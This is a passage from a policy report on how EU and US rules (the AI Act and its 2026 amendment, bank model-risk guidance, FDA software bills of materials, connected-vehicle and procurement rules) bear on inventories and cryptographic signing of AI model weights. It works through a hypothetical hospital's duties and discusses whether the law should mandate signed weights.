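The duty also falls on whoever provides the whole system. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analyzes the original proposal for the Act, explains that a model is not an AI system on its own. A developer that only publishes weights therefore wouldn't have to meet this requirement. The final Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from much of that paperwork unless their models are among the most capable. Developers of the most capable models must also protect them against attacks.

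The documentation rules for high-risk systems come closer to an inventory. Providers have to explain how they used or modified third-party pre-trained models, and list the versions of relevant software. Morgan Lewis thinks these rules overlap enough with the G7 elements that an AI bill of materials could help a provider comply. But the documentation, like a bill of materials, describes only one system.

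The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, for which the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example, start on 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act.

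The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act where product law protects people equally well. A maker of medical AI should follow both sets of rules, because the Commission could still change which set covers what before 2028.

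### Banks have inventories, but LLMs fall outside the guidance

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory with information on every model in use, in development or recently retired. Many people still cite the guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, but it is no longer in force.

The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes an inventory of models in use or under development as "common industry practice". The regulators say an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. They also say they won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

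The new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. A bank's statistical formula for credit scores is therefore within its scope, but an LLM that writes to customers about their loans is not. The regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

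In November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework has 16 components, beginning with a documented purpose and permitted use for each system. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

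The record should include each system's permitted use. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. A list of files and digests couldn't show this difference in risk. A bill of materials that follows the G7 elements might not either, because the working group considered a separate field for a system's level of autonomy and left it out, according to Morgan Lewis.

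Banks may need an inventory even without a rule. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, describes American regulators asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. To answer this for its models, a bank has to know which model every adapter and quantised copy came from, because someone may have renamed the copy. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports the law firm Polsinelli's advice that banks catalogue their AI, including features inside other companies' products. Suppliers can switch the model behind such a feature under an existing contract, so the bank should also ask which model it uses.

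### Medical devices, cars and government suppliers in the US

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which are roughly medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company that applies to sell one must give the FDA a software bill of materials. According to Morgan Lewis, the bill must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The FDA may refuse to accept the application if the bill is inadequate.

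The section doesn't name model weights, so a manufacturer that puts an open-weight LLM in a device might list the model as an open-source component, or list only the program that runs it. Morgan Lewis advises manufacturers of devices with AI to consider the G7 elements alongside this duty. FDA guidance on device cybersecurity comes closer to model signing, since it recommends, but does not require, that devices accept only software updates they can authenticate cryptographically.

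The Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cars as part of a rule restricting certain connected-vehicle hardware and software with links to China or Russia. Companies would have had to submit a bill of materials with a yearly declaration. The department weakened this requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule instead requires them to certify that they have checked their supply chains. They must also keep supporting documents, which may include a bill of materials, and provide them if the department asks.

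Rules for suppliers to the federal government have also become looser. Until January 2026, the White House budget office told agencies to collect a statement from each supplier about how securely it developed its software. The office then withdrew that instruction and left agencies to decide based on risk. An agency can still ask for a bill of materials, so a supplier's duties depend largely on its contract.

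Defence suppliers may face stricter terms. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. A company that sells models to the military should check that framework and its contract before delivering unsigned weights.

### What the rules leave to the hospital

Suppose the hospital is in the US and buys a hypothetical bedside monitor with a built-in LLM that summarises alarms. The manufacturer must give the FDA a bill of materials, but the hospital will need to request its own copy and add the locations and approvals itself.

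Data-protection law applies to the hospital directly. The American health privacy rules, HIPAA, require it to assess the risks to electronic patient records and protect them from improper changes. If the hospital were in the EU, the GDPR would require it to record what it does with personal data and why, and to secure the data in proportion to the risk. The GDPR record would probably have an entry for "writing discharge letters", but it wouldn't need to include the digest of the model that writes them.

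A hospital could therefore have its data-protection records in order without listing the laptop copy. But if that copy leaked patients' details, the hospital would find it hard to show its security was adequate when it hadn't known the copy existed.

| Component | What an outside party has to supply | What the hospital still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LLM in the bedside monitor | A bill of materials for the FDA, which may not list the weights | Get a copy, ask for the weights' digest, and record each monitor's location and permitted use |
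| Base model on the server | In the EU, documentation from the developer, with exemptions for open-weight models | Record the exact version, digest and approval |
| Adapter for discharge letters | Nothing, because the hospital made it | Create the whole record and sign the adapter |
| Quantised copy on the laptops | Probably nothing, if quantworks gives it away | Create the whole record, or replace the copy with its own |
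| The doctor's favourite chatbot model | Nothing specific to the hospital | Find it, then approve or remove it |

The letter-writing assistant probably isn't a medical device if the hospital intends it only to write first drafts from information doctors have already entered. It could become one if the hospital also used it to recommend doses. In the EU, the hospital might then count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to write the technical documentation itself.

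The EU's July amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which is one of the ways AI in a regulated product can become high-risk. A tool intended solely to assist users or save time no longer counts as a safety component merely because it runs inside a regulated product. This spares makers of harmless features a lot of paperwork. But the test depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, and a letter-writing tool that has been tampered with could still put the wrong dose in a letter.

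### Should the law require signed weights?

Many genuine publishers don't sign their models, so a missing signature is weak evidence that something is wrong, and a loader that blocked every unsigned model would block many good ones. One hospital can't change this, but a legal duty to sign could. If all serious publishers signed, it would be much easier to block unsigned models.

Publishers also have too little reason to sign voluntarily, because they do the work while most of the benefit goes to the people who download the model. Maven requires signatures, and nearly all of its packages have them, but Schorlemmer and colleagues found that many of those signatures were unsound. Publishers rushing to meet a legal deadline might produce many more signatures that nobody can verify.

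A law would also have to specify whose signature counts. If any valid signature were enough, attackers could comply by signing their own malicious models. Requiring a verified legal identity would exclude more attackers, but also volunteers who have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym.

Computing time is the smallest burden of signing for a small publisher. Suppose a volunteer has uploaded 200 quantised models of 5 gigabytes each. Hashing them all at the speed of Dhekne's library, about 325 megabytes per second, would take around 51 minutes. The volunteer would also have to learn the tools, protect a key or account for years, answer people whose checks fail, and replace the signatures if someone stole the key. A large company can give these jobs to a security team, but a volunteer who faced a fine for a mistake might stop uploading. People without an IT department would then lose a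 convenient source of models that run on a laptop.

The car companies' objection to bills of materials applies less to signatures. A signature file reveals file names, digests and the signer's identity, but not how the publisher made the model. For an open-weight model, most of what the file reveals is already public.

Another reason for caution is that some signing tools are still at an early stage. A law that named a particular format could force publishers to keep using it after a better one appeared. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a verifiable signature and leaving the format open, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for bills of materials.

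A narrower duty would probably work better than one for everybody. A rule could require companies that sell models for high-risk uses to sign them, since these companies have the staff to do it and customers who depend on them. Model hubs could sign everyone else's uploads automatically, as Kaggle's prototype does, so that volunteers would have little extra work. A hub's signature would give users weaker assurance than one from the model's author.

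None of this would protect patients unless hospitals and other users also had to check the signatures. The EU might not need a new law to require this for high-risk systems, because Article 15 already requires protection against tampering. The standards that explain how to comply could include checking each model's digest and signer before it loads.
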